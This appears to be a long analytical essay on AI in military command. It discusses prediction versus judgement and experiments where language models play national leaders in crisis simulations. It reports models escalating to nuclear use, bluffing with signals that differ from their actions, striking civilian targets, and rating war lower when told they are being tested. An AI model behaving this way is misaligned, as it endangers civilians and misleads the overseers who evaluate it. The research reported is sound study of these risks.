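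A better forecast can still reverse the decision. If success is valued at 100 and failure at −300, the improvement from 70% to 80% raises the expected value of attacking from −20 to +20. But even if the attack were certain to succeed, and failure dropped out of the calculation, someone would still have to decide whether the victory was worth the soldiers and civilians who would die for it, a judgement already included in the value of 100.

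Even using an expected value is a choice, because it gives the average result over many repetitions, and a government fights a particular war only once. A small country might refuse a gamble with an expected value of +25 if losing meant the end of the state. A decision theorist would reply, fairly, that the country has set *L* too low, but someone still has to judge how much worse the end of the state is than a lost battle.

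The Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 went wrong partly because of the forecast. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) recounts that President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba. Their report gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success", and senior officials repeatedly cited that judgement in the following weeks. According to *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015), the officer who wrote the phrase had meant odds of three to one against, or a 25% chance. If success is valued at 100, a 25% chance justifies an attack only if the harm from failure is less than about 33. An official who took "fair" to mean 60% would have accepted harm of up to 150. A program that printed "25%" would have helped Kennedy, however much harm he thought a failure would do.

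### Who sets the values

In the example, a general may well know best how the army would fight without its allies. The alliance also has value for trade, later wars and promises to other countries, which are the government's responsibility. Voters or a legislature can remove a government that judges that value badly. Goldfarb and Lindsay call setting the aims and limits of a mission the "consummate act of judgment" and treat it as a matter of political preferences and moral values. Commanders make some value judgements themselves, such as how many losses to risk for one hill, but within limits political leaders set.

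This argument depends more on who is entitled to decide than on who is more skilled. Suppose a program could estimate what citizens want more accurately than their ministers can. Its estimates would be like the results of an excellent opinion poll, which have no authority to make law. A government could choose to follow them, but that decision would be the government's.

An alliance has no single set of values to give a program. Suppose two members both value success at 100, but one rates the harm of failure at 150 and the other at 300. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of success, the first wants to attack and the second doesn't. Software that averaged the two harm figures would use 225, get an expected value of +2.5 and recommend an attack that the second government had never accepted. The allies can only settle this by negotiating, and they may agree on an action while still disagreeing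 about why.

Aims also change as a war goes on. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United Nations called for help to repel the attack. In September General Douglas MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front, and the invading army collapsed. The Truman administration let him cross the old border to unify Korea by force. Chinese troops intervened in the autumn and drove the UN forces back, and by the following spring the administration wanted a settlement near the line where the war had begun. MacArthur pressed publicly for a wider war against China, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

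In June 1950, the United States' whole aim in Korea was to restore the old border. By October that outcome would have seemed a missed opportunity, and by December a rather good result. If Truman's cabinet had fixed the value of each outcome at the start of the war, those values would have been out of date twice within six months. This was partly because aims change with what looks possible, and unification became worth considering only once it looked achievable.

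Collecting more data doesn't stop goals from changing. The United States gathered petabytes of data in Afghanistan, but War on the Rocks' *The Pitfalls and Possibilities of the Measurement Revolution for National Security* reports that it rarely informed strategy, because priorities conflicted and the benchmarks of success kept changing. Some of this was mismanagement, but a program that optimised for the number of Afghan troops trained would still have pursued that aim after priorities had changed.

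The enemy can change the values too. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an opponent who faces good predictions to change the problem, for example by choosing targets that are morally harder to attack or by trying to weaken an alliance's cohesion. An enemy that can't reduce the 70% may be able to raise a loss from 150 to 300.

### Practical wisdom and its limits

Many soldiers would say that no formula captures how a good commander decides. Aristotle called this kind of judgement practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case when general rules don't settle what to do. People acquire it through experience. Clausewitz wrote of "genius" in a similar sense. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) applies Clausewitz's idea to AI. He argues that commanders draw on experience, emotion and culture to make sense of a new situation, and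 that an optimised algorithm can't encode things people care about, such as mercy and compassion.

In the example of the offensive, an experienced officer would show practical wisdom by thinking of the alliance before anyone calculated anything. The program may multiply correctly but still work from a list of consequences that omits the alliance.

MacArthur's record in Korea is a problem for the argument from experience. He had about half a century of it when he proved the Joint Chiefs' doubts about his Inchon plan wrong, but a month after the landing he told Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention, which was disastrously wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it becomes reliable where the environment is regular and people get plenty of practice with feedback. A captain can practise river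 crossings dozens of times, but hardly anyone has decided more than once or twice whether to risk a war with a great power, and the result may take years to become clear. So experience probably helps more with tactical decisions than with strategic ones, although people usually cite it to defend human control over strategic decisions.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assesses about 2,000 national security officials and finds their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". An overconfident official who is 90% sure of something is right much less than 90% of the time. This weakens the case for leaving forecasting to experienced people. It is less of a problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay, because overconfidence is a fault in prediction, and under their theory machines can take over much of the predicting.

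People also value outcomes inconsistently. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When other students read that 400 people would die under the same option, only 22% chose it. The result may not apply to military or political leaders, but if similar wording can change a cabinet's choice, the staff officer who drafts the briefing slide has more influence than anyone intended.

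### A contest without fixed rules

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), the international relations scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that command depends on abductive logic, while machine learning uses inductive logic. Induction draws a general pattern from many cases. Abduction looks for the best explanation of one puzzling fact. Suppose a patrol finds a bridge intact after the enemy had two days to blow it up. A commander reasoning inductively might conclude that the enemy was probably in a hurry, because retreating armies have often left bridges standing through haste. A commander reasoning abductively would look for an explanation of this particular bridge, and might suspect that the enemy plans to come back across it. Hunter and Bowen hold that neither logic can replace the other, so more data or computing power won't make AI fit to command.

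However, a system that learns by induction can still produce explanations when asked. Current language models readily offer several reasons why the bridge is standing, including the counterattack. Experiments are needed to find out whether they pick the right one often enough, since that can't be inferred from how they learned. Gallitelli adds that military intelligence already rests partly on induction, as when analysts study an enemy's recent operations. In a passage that Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* quotes, Hunter and Bowen themselves say that command needs several kinds of inference and "the good judgement to know when to use each one". This claim is easier to defend than the one about abduction alone, but unlike that one, it doesn't rule machines out by definition.

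Hunter and Bowen also argue that war isn't a game. Programs have beaten champions at Go, where the rules never change, both players agree on what counts as winning, and the program can play itself millions of times. Johnson likewise writes that an adversary in war often tries to change the rules or invent new ones. The two sides in a war also don't agree on what counts as winning. In an interview with the podcast Angry Planet, Hunter and Bowen discussed how killing more doesn't mean winning more, which the American commanders in Vietnam learned after Tet.

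Language models weaken the part of this argument about rules, because they can suggest moves that nobody put on a list. The part about the score is much stronger. A Go program can become superhuman without anyone understanding its moves, because anyone can check who won. Some contributors to War on the Rocks want advanced AI to shape command decisions in a similar way, and foresee commanders carrying out brilliant but incomprehensible strategies. In the example, such a strategy might have an 80% chance of success because it sacrifices the alliance. A leader who doesn't understand the plan can't see what it sacrifices, and has no agreed score to check afterwards.

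### Can a machine be given the values?

Governments already state some values in advance, for example in rules of engagement that forbid an attack near a hospital and in NATO's conditions for moving a logistics base. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that where people can specify their judgement precisely, a machine can apply it many times. The machine may also apply it more fairly than a tired officer would.

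To write a list of values for strategic decisions, someone would have to foresee the cases it must cover. The first calculation omitted the alliance because nobody had thought of it, and a written list would have omitted it too. Governments also have reasons not to write such figures down. If a document assigning a value to an ally leaked, it could cause the split it was meant to prevent. An enemy who knew exactly what a government would tolerate could go almost that far with impunity.

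A program might infer a leader's values from past choices. Suppose a president once refused an attack that had a 70% chance of success, with success valued at 100. The president must then have judged the harm from failure to be greater than 233. If the president later approved a similar attack with an 80% chance of success, they must have judged that harm to be less than 400. These two decisions put the harm between 233 and 400, and further decisions would narrow the range.

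This works only if the president believed the forecasts. If the president privately put the first attack's chances at 60%, the refusal shows only that the president rated the harm of failure above 150. The program can only estimate how much of the choice came from values and how much from beliefs. If the president was overconfident, as most officials are, the program's estimate of the president's values would be distorted. Past choices may also have been mistakes that the president regrets.

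Language models may not require a list or a history. A current model's answer to a question about the offensive would quite likely cover the alliance without prompting, and the model can produce arguments about which aims deserve priority. Machines can therefore do more than make predictions. According to Georgia Tech (2022), Lindsay himself left open whether parts of judgement could be automated. But a model's ranking of aims comes from its training data, its developers and the wording of the question, and experiments that put models in the role of national leaders are only beginning to show what that ranking is. No voter or parliament would have chosen the ranking, even if it were wise.

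### Software that questions the commander

Some researchers would rather have AI improve a commander's reasoning than replace it. Given a 70% chance of success, such a program would show that attacking makes sense only if the harm from failure is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of success. It would then prompt the leader to judge whether that is true, without recommending for or against the attack. It could also list consequences the staff had left out, or set out the case for the enemy's best reply. If the same leader had turned down better odds a month earlier, it could flag the difference and prompt the leader to explain what has changed. Describing every option both in lives saved and in lives lost would guard against the framing effect Tversky and Kahneman found.

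This use suits the evidence better than either extreme. People are inconsistent and forget things, and software is good at checking for both. A person still has the authority to decide, and might decide better after an awkward question. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, similarly argues that armies should judge AI by how well it works within a team of people and machines, not by the model's reliability alone. Judging it that way would require giving the same decisions to staffs with and without the questioning program. The results would be stronger evidence than a higher score for the program alone.

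The questions a program asks still influence leaders. If it always asks about the alliance and never about civilians, they will think more about the alliance. *Neocentaur* warns of a "minotaur drift", in which people gradually defer to the machine, and recommends avoiding it altogether at the strategic level. After a year of clear, good questions from a program, leaders might trust it enough to start deferring to it.

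### Where prediction and judgement blur

Johnson doubts that anyone can keep prediction and judgement apart in practice, because commanders under stress hand over more of their thinking to machines, organisations politicise intelligence, allies differ about risk and ethics, and rival states fear being the slower side. He cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people if it selects what they see without disclosing what it left out. Johnson concludes that restricting AI to the tactical level would do little to limit its influence, because tactical decisions can have strategic effects.

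The offensive shows how the blurring can happen without any pressure. Whether a failed attack would split the alliance is itself a prediction. Suppose a split would add 150 to the basic loss of 150. If a program puts the chance of a split after a failure at 40%, the expected loss from failure is 210, and attacking is still worthwhile. At 70% the expected loss is 255, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. The decision changes at about 56%. An analyst who leaves the alliance out of the model because the data is poor has in effect set that chance to zero. The analyst may regard this as a technical choice, and the leader who receives the result will probably never hear of it.

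Human staffs make the same kind of choice, so the blurring of prediction and judgement isn't peculiar to AI. Johnson goes further, arguing that AI can't reliably complement people in understanding a strategic situation at all. That seems too strong, since a program that had printed "25%" in 1961 would have helped even if someone else had to weigh the consequences. His objection works better against the simple version of Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory, in which the machine predicts, the leader judges and the two tasks are fully separate. A staff can reduce the blurring by giving the leader the forecast, the list of consequences it covers and the level of harm at which the choice would reverse, instead of a single recommendation. But someone has to decide what counts as failure before the first simulation runs, and a programmer or planner will do it if the leader doesn't.

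## What language models do when they play national leaders in a crisis

The choice of what counts as failure matters even more when a staff consults a language model, because the model will produce an answer even if no one has specified what the government values. Researchers have studied such answers by having models play national leaders in invented crises. They describe a country and its rivals, give the model a list of actions or let it write its own, and record what it does each turn. The models often escalate, but how far they go depends heavily on the goals, time limits and rules the researchers set. This is a narrower finding than the one the experiments are known for, that AI readily starts nuclear wars.

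### The experiments of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated world of eight nations, named after colours and loosely based on real countries. Some wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation wrote its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then summarised the consequences. The researchers didn't mention a simulation in the prompts and told the models that their actions would have real effects.

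The experiment covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even from the peaceful start. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one of them launched nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. The experiment also had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have escalated less.

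*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with teams of people in a simulated crisis. The 214 human participants had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, and were divided into 48 teams. Each team advised a US president as an American carrier group faced a large number of Chinese militia boats in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the team recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the president had used the weapon, it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o got the same briefing, with instructions to simulate a team of people discussing it.

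The teams could choose among 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of them. That number fell to ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. With 48 human teams, however, the researchers could have missed some real differences.

In this experiment, the models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less aggressive in others, although people often cite it as proof that models are more aggressive. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets, which could lead to escalation.

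The simulated teams were less convincing as groups of people. Their members hardly argued, and describing them as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The president's orders listed three priorities in order of importance: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the carrier group, and avoiding escalation. When the researchers added this list to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. It may simply have put the first priority ahead of the third, as the list told it to, but a president who had asked for restraint probably wouldn't have expected this result.

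### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes the most detailed experiment of this kind. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

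Each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, forecasts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action needn't match, so a model can bluff. Both sides move at the same time, and neither sees the other's choice until the turn is over.

The actions form a ladder of 30 steps, which Payne adapted from one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The program gives each step a number, but the models see only a description. Eight steps are concessions, from a symbolic gesture (−5) to complete surrender (−95). Zero is a return to the starting positions. Maximum conventional war is 100, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward is 175, and a first nuclear strike on a military target is 450. A threat to destroy major cities is 850, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population is 1,000.

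After each turn, the program compares the two numbers and gives territory to the side with the higher one, roughly in proportion to the gap. A side wins outright once it is five points ahead. The program also simulates accidents. Whenever a model chooses a step at 125 or above, there is a 5 to 15% chance that the program replaces it with one that is one to three steps higher. The program tells the model that its move was an accident, but shows the opponent only the result.

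In every game, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning it at least announced that it was considering nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of its games.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Threat against cities (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
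| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, although losing models sometimes fought less hard. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of their decisions.

The models also sent each other misleading signals. At low levels of escalation, Claude's action matched its signal 84% of the time, but when it chose actions above 200, it usually escalated further than it had signaled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. GPT-5.2 mostly signaled restraint and then acted with restraint, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further.

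GPT-5.2's behaviour differed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest level per game was 175, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, the median was 900, and it won six of eight games. The difference is roughly that between moving nuclear weapons forward and threatening to destroy cities, though the ladder's numbers only rank the levels and don't measure how much worse one is than another. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

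Win rates from so few games are weak evidence. A player with an even chance in each game would lose four in a row about 6% of the time. The difference in escalation is harder to explain by chance. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or more in one of six cases without a deadline (counting both sides of its game against itself) and in all eight games with a deadline.

### What the headline figures mean

Payne gives the figure of 95% twice. In the paper's main results, it is the share of games in which *both* sides engaged in nuclear signalling. In a later discussion, it is the share in which the models used tactical nuclear weapons, and many accounts of the tournament repeat this second figure. Both can be right, since 95% is 20 games out of 21, and neither side went above 125 in the game between two copies of GPT-5.2.

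The 95% for tactical use counts every game in which either side reached 450. Individual models used nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the category includes the threat at 850 and a final warning at 950. An appendix mentions three cases in which a side apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, although it is often said to have done so twice. The mistake also appears in some of the paper's own footnotes. In one game GPT-5.2 chose the final warning, and in another it chose a set of tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike.

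Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts raised the option of telling the opponent about them, but no model ever explained that an escalation had been unintended. Some treated looking reckless as a possible advantage, and their opponents tended to interpret the accidents as deliberate.

The effect of deadlines is also less certain than the medians suggest, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. The games without deadlines concerned the credibility of an alliance and the rise of a rival power, while those with deadlines concerned mineral rights, a military standoff, a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. The briefing for the nuclear attack scenario said that failure to act first meant certain destruction and that success required decisive nuclear action. Many people might escalate after reading that, even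 without a deadline.

The contest over mineral rights is better evidence, since its briefing mentions neither nuclear weapons nor national survival, and GPT-5.2 still reached at least 450 in both of its games. But GPT-5.2 was also told that whoever held more territory at the deadline would get everything. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. In his appendix, he mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the program enforced no deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. That is the right comparison, but he gives no figures for it.

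Nuclear escalation usually failed to make the opposing model back down, though Payne's figures for how often it succeeded differ. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for his university's website, reports that opponents backed down 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the paper, the 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. For tactical use, the main text gives 18% and an appendix gives 14%, or 4 cases out of 28.

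### Why the models escalate

The models may have learned to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic authors on nuclear strategy wrote mainly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to calm a conventional war before it turns nuclear, or how to stop a nuclear war after limited use. The training data of a model trained on this literature therefore includes many arguments for escalating and few for holding back.

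Panda and Reddie also object to treating games between models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement. The players bring their own experience and professional beliefs, and much of the value comes from asking them afterwards why they did what they did. A game between models therefore provides data about models but little evidence of how human leaders would behave. This is a good objection to using such games to forecast a real crisis. It has less force for a commander deciding whether to take a model's advice, because the commander needs to know how the model behaves.

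Contributors to War on the Rocks suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives. They had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, and let them write their own moves. In the first round, the models set their own objectives and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

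There were only a few runs of each version, and the contributors say their results don't show which of the two explanations is right. Unlike Payne's games, theirs left goals open and allowed free moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. Free moves are also a problem because a referee has to decide what each one achieves. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI models referee 378 moves from nine games while keeping the dice rolls fixed. Running a referee again changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust odds from a rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it set the odds freely. If a language model refereed the border dispute, part of the difference between a few runs could come from the referee.

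Payne's rules support the explanation based on objectives. They gave territory to whichever side acted more aggressively, so a concession lost ground unless the opponent conceded more. In the game between two copies of Claude, one side was 3.95 points behind on the fifth turn but won outright on the seventh, when it threatened the enemy's cities and its opponent made a lesser nuclear threat. A real threat doesn't move the front line within a day. The rules also gave less weight to threats against cities until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which increased the advantage of using one. The models couldn't see the scoring numbers, but they could see how much territory they held, so their refusal to concede may partly have been a sensible response to this game.

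The rules can't explain why models behaved differently under them. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a 16-turn game. A game between GPT-5.2 and Claude peaked at 575, and two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without passing 125. These are single games, but a much larger test by Jensen and colleagues also found differences between models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that they tested seven models on 400 scenarios, and that a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were also most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Both the model and its instructions therefore seem to matter, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

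Some of the difference between models may come from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. Payne suggests that raters prefer calm answers, which gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that looming defeat could overcome. Rivera's 2024 results fit Payne's suggestion, since GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, escalated the most. But Payne can't test the idea because he has no access to OpenAI's training data. Panda and Reddie attribute to him nearly the opposite view, that this training makes models escalate.

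More realistic scenarios have produced less dramatic results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. He gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from earlier wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear first use tended to come when one side was about to lose the conventional campaign. It often stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Exercises with human players led Keay to the same view of when first use is most likely. However, he gives no rates, and the model may agree with human players partly because he gave it findings from human wargames.

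### How much one sentence can change

If a goal in the prompt can increase escalation, other instructions should be able to reduce it. Elbaum and Panter tested this by repeating Rivera's peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each version ten times and scored each action from −2, for moves such as peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
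|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risk of an unwanted response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make the model's output almost free of randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. With the instruction to think about de-escalation, there were no nuclear attacks, compared with roughly six across the ten original runs.

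Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a staff without technical training can reduce escalation at no financial cost. But the results come from one small model, and the experiment didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a government could get an excellent score by giving in to every demand. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost every game it played against another model. If 50 words can make a model much less aggressive, a careless staff officer could just as easily make it more aggressive.

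The most recent experiment suggests that testing a model can change its answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. The prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as either low or high, giving 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, from 0 (definitely no war) to 100 (definitely war).

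The average rating was 20.7. Chupilkin then repeated everything but added one sentence at the start telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average fell to 7.3, and every model's rating went down. The average for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from about 27 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. The relative weight of civilian victims hardly changed on average, so this shift doesn't show greater concern for civilians. The models mainly gave less weight to success and domestic support, and also to military victims and economic cost. In the earlier example of an offensive with a 70% chance of success, this would be like changing the values of victory and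 defeat without changing any facts about the war.

A ministry that tests a model before buying it might therefore see more peaceful advice than its staff will get when they use it. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. He warns that low ratings in such a simple task don't show that a model is safe for military use.

The language of the prompt may also affect a model's restraint. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether the cultural associations of Japanese can strengthen that restraint, and notes that Payne ran all his games in English.

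A model that is reluctant to start a war may still choose unlawful targets when fighting one. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. Drinkall concludes that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses a level of legal and moral risk.

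Most of these choices were tactical, but one result is relevant to strategy. Drinkall scored the civilian harm expected from the models' choices, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that starts with acceptable recommendations may therefore make unacceptable ones later, even if its instructions stay the same.

### From simulated leader to adviser

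Newer models have superseded nearly all of those used in the crisis games. Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when Payne's paper appeared. Chupilkin tested more recent models, but asked them for single ratings instead of having them play out a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The percentages for any one model will soon be out of date, if they aren't already. Sensitivity to wording has lasted longer, appearing in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so commanders would be wiser to base their plans on that than on a particular model's record.

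Human leaders escalate too, as Truman's government did when it sent troops across the 38th parallel in Korea. People playing wargames may escalate more readily than real leaders, because the games encourage them to act, as contributors to War on the Rocks point out. A fair comparison would put experts and models in the same game. Lamparth and colleagues did that, but with models that are now obsolete, and Payne's tournament had no human players.

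In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both steps would count as concessions on Payne's ladder, whereas the models made none in more than 600 decisions. But one crisis can't show what people generally do. Payne adds that luck may partly explain why no crisis between great powers since 1945 has ended in nuclear use, and that the next one might.

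The experiments therefore show that a single recommendation from a model is weak evidence about the crisis, since the wording of the question may have produced it, but not that a human leader would decide better. If a model advises a commander to strike Red's ports, the staff could ask again without the deadline, then with the aim of restoring the border instead of winning, and then with another company's model. They could also ask for the best case for a concession, which the models in Payne's games never chose even when it was listed as an option.

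If the advice changes, the staff has found an assumption that the commander needs to judge. Unchanged advice is mildly reassuring, but models trained on the same books on strategy may share the same bias. Running one model a thousand times doesn't remove that bias, just as extra runs don't correct a wrong figure in a combat simulation. Officers under pressure may not make such checks.

Advice that varies with the wording is a defect, and developers may well correct it. But even a perfectly consistent model would need someone to tell it whether Red should insist on settling the dispute on its own terms. The only nuclear war in the border games came just after an instruction to insist on this.

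## Whether commanders can check the machine's advice in time

Every check on a model's advice takes time, including asking it the same question in several ways. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, the US military made such a check very late. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives more of their account, first published by CNN. A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated as ordinary intelligence.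 Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it, and stopped the operation.

The account rests on anonymous sources, and the command involved didn't comment. If the account is right, an operation that looked tactical nearly had strategic consequences, because boarding the ship risked a confrontation with a country outside the war. A human check prevented the boarding, but the military had already begun an operation based on the report before anyone asked where the report came from. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint standard for catching them.

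### How an approval becomes empty

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A commander with full authority to refuse an order can still add nothing to the decision, for instance when the software has left the best option off the list.

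A commander's approval can also fail as a check because the evidence behind the advice is hidden. Once the report on the Chinese ship was in the usual format, it looked like the work of a human analyst. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how this problem could get worse. One AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose a response. If the exercise label gets lost, an officer receives three documents that agree with one another because they all derive from the same fictional strike, and comparing them would only make the officer more confident.

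An increase in targets can leave analysts less time to check each one, even if nobody orders them to work faster. If 50 analysts each spend ten hours a day verifying 1,000 targets between them, they have half an hour for each target, enough to find a recent satellite image and search for the building's name. With 5,000 targets a day, the number Manson reports for Maven after it acquired language models, they have six minutes for each.

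Officers who leave routine planning to software lose the practice they need to check it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the failures left for people to handle tend to be the hardest.

Finally, people are reluctant to overrule a system that is usually right, often with good reason. Suppose a program correctly classifies 95% of buildings as military or civilian, an officer correctly classifies 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 18.5% of the buildings. The program alone will be right on 14.25% of all buildings and the officer alone on 4.25%, so when they disagree, the program is right about 77% of the time.

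An officer who always defers to the program therefore gets 95% of the buildings right, and one who always insists on their own judgement gets 85%. But the officer who always defers catches none of the program's mistakes, so the army could abolish the approval without changing any result. To do better than the program, the officer needs information that identifies the 4.25%, such as a recent photograph that the program never received. Seniority and general experience won't help much unless they supply that kind of information.

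### The experiment with West Point cadets

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse than others who had no aid. They made what psychologists call errors of omission, missing events when the aid gave no alert. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted other instruments they knew to be reliable.

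In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to test for errors of commission. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, described in Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). That survey found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much. People who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it, and overtrust levelled off among those who knew most.

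Each participant had to say whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

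Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. Cadets did so more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) than when it wasn't (4.6%). For the public, the description made almost no difference (11.7% against 11.4%). Neither group distinguished much between the algorithm and the human analyst.

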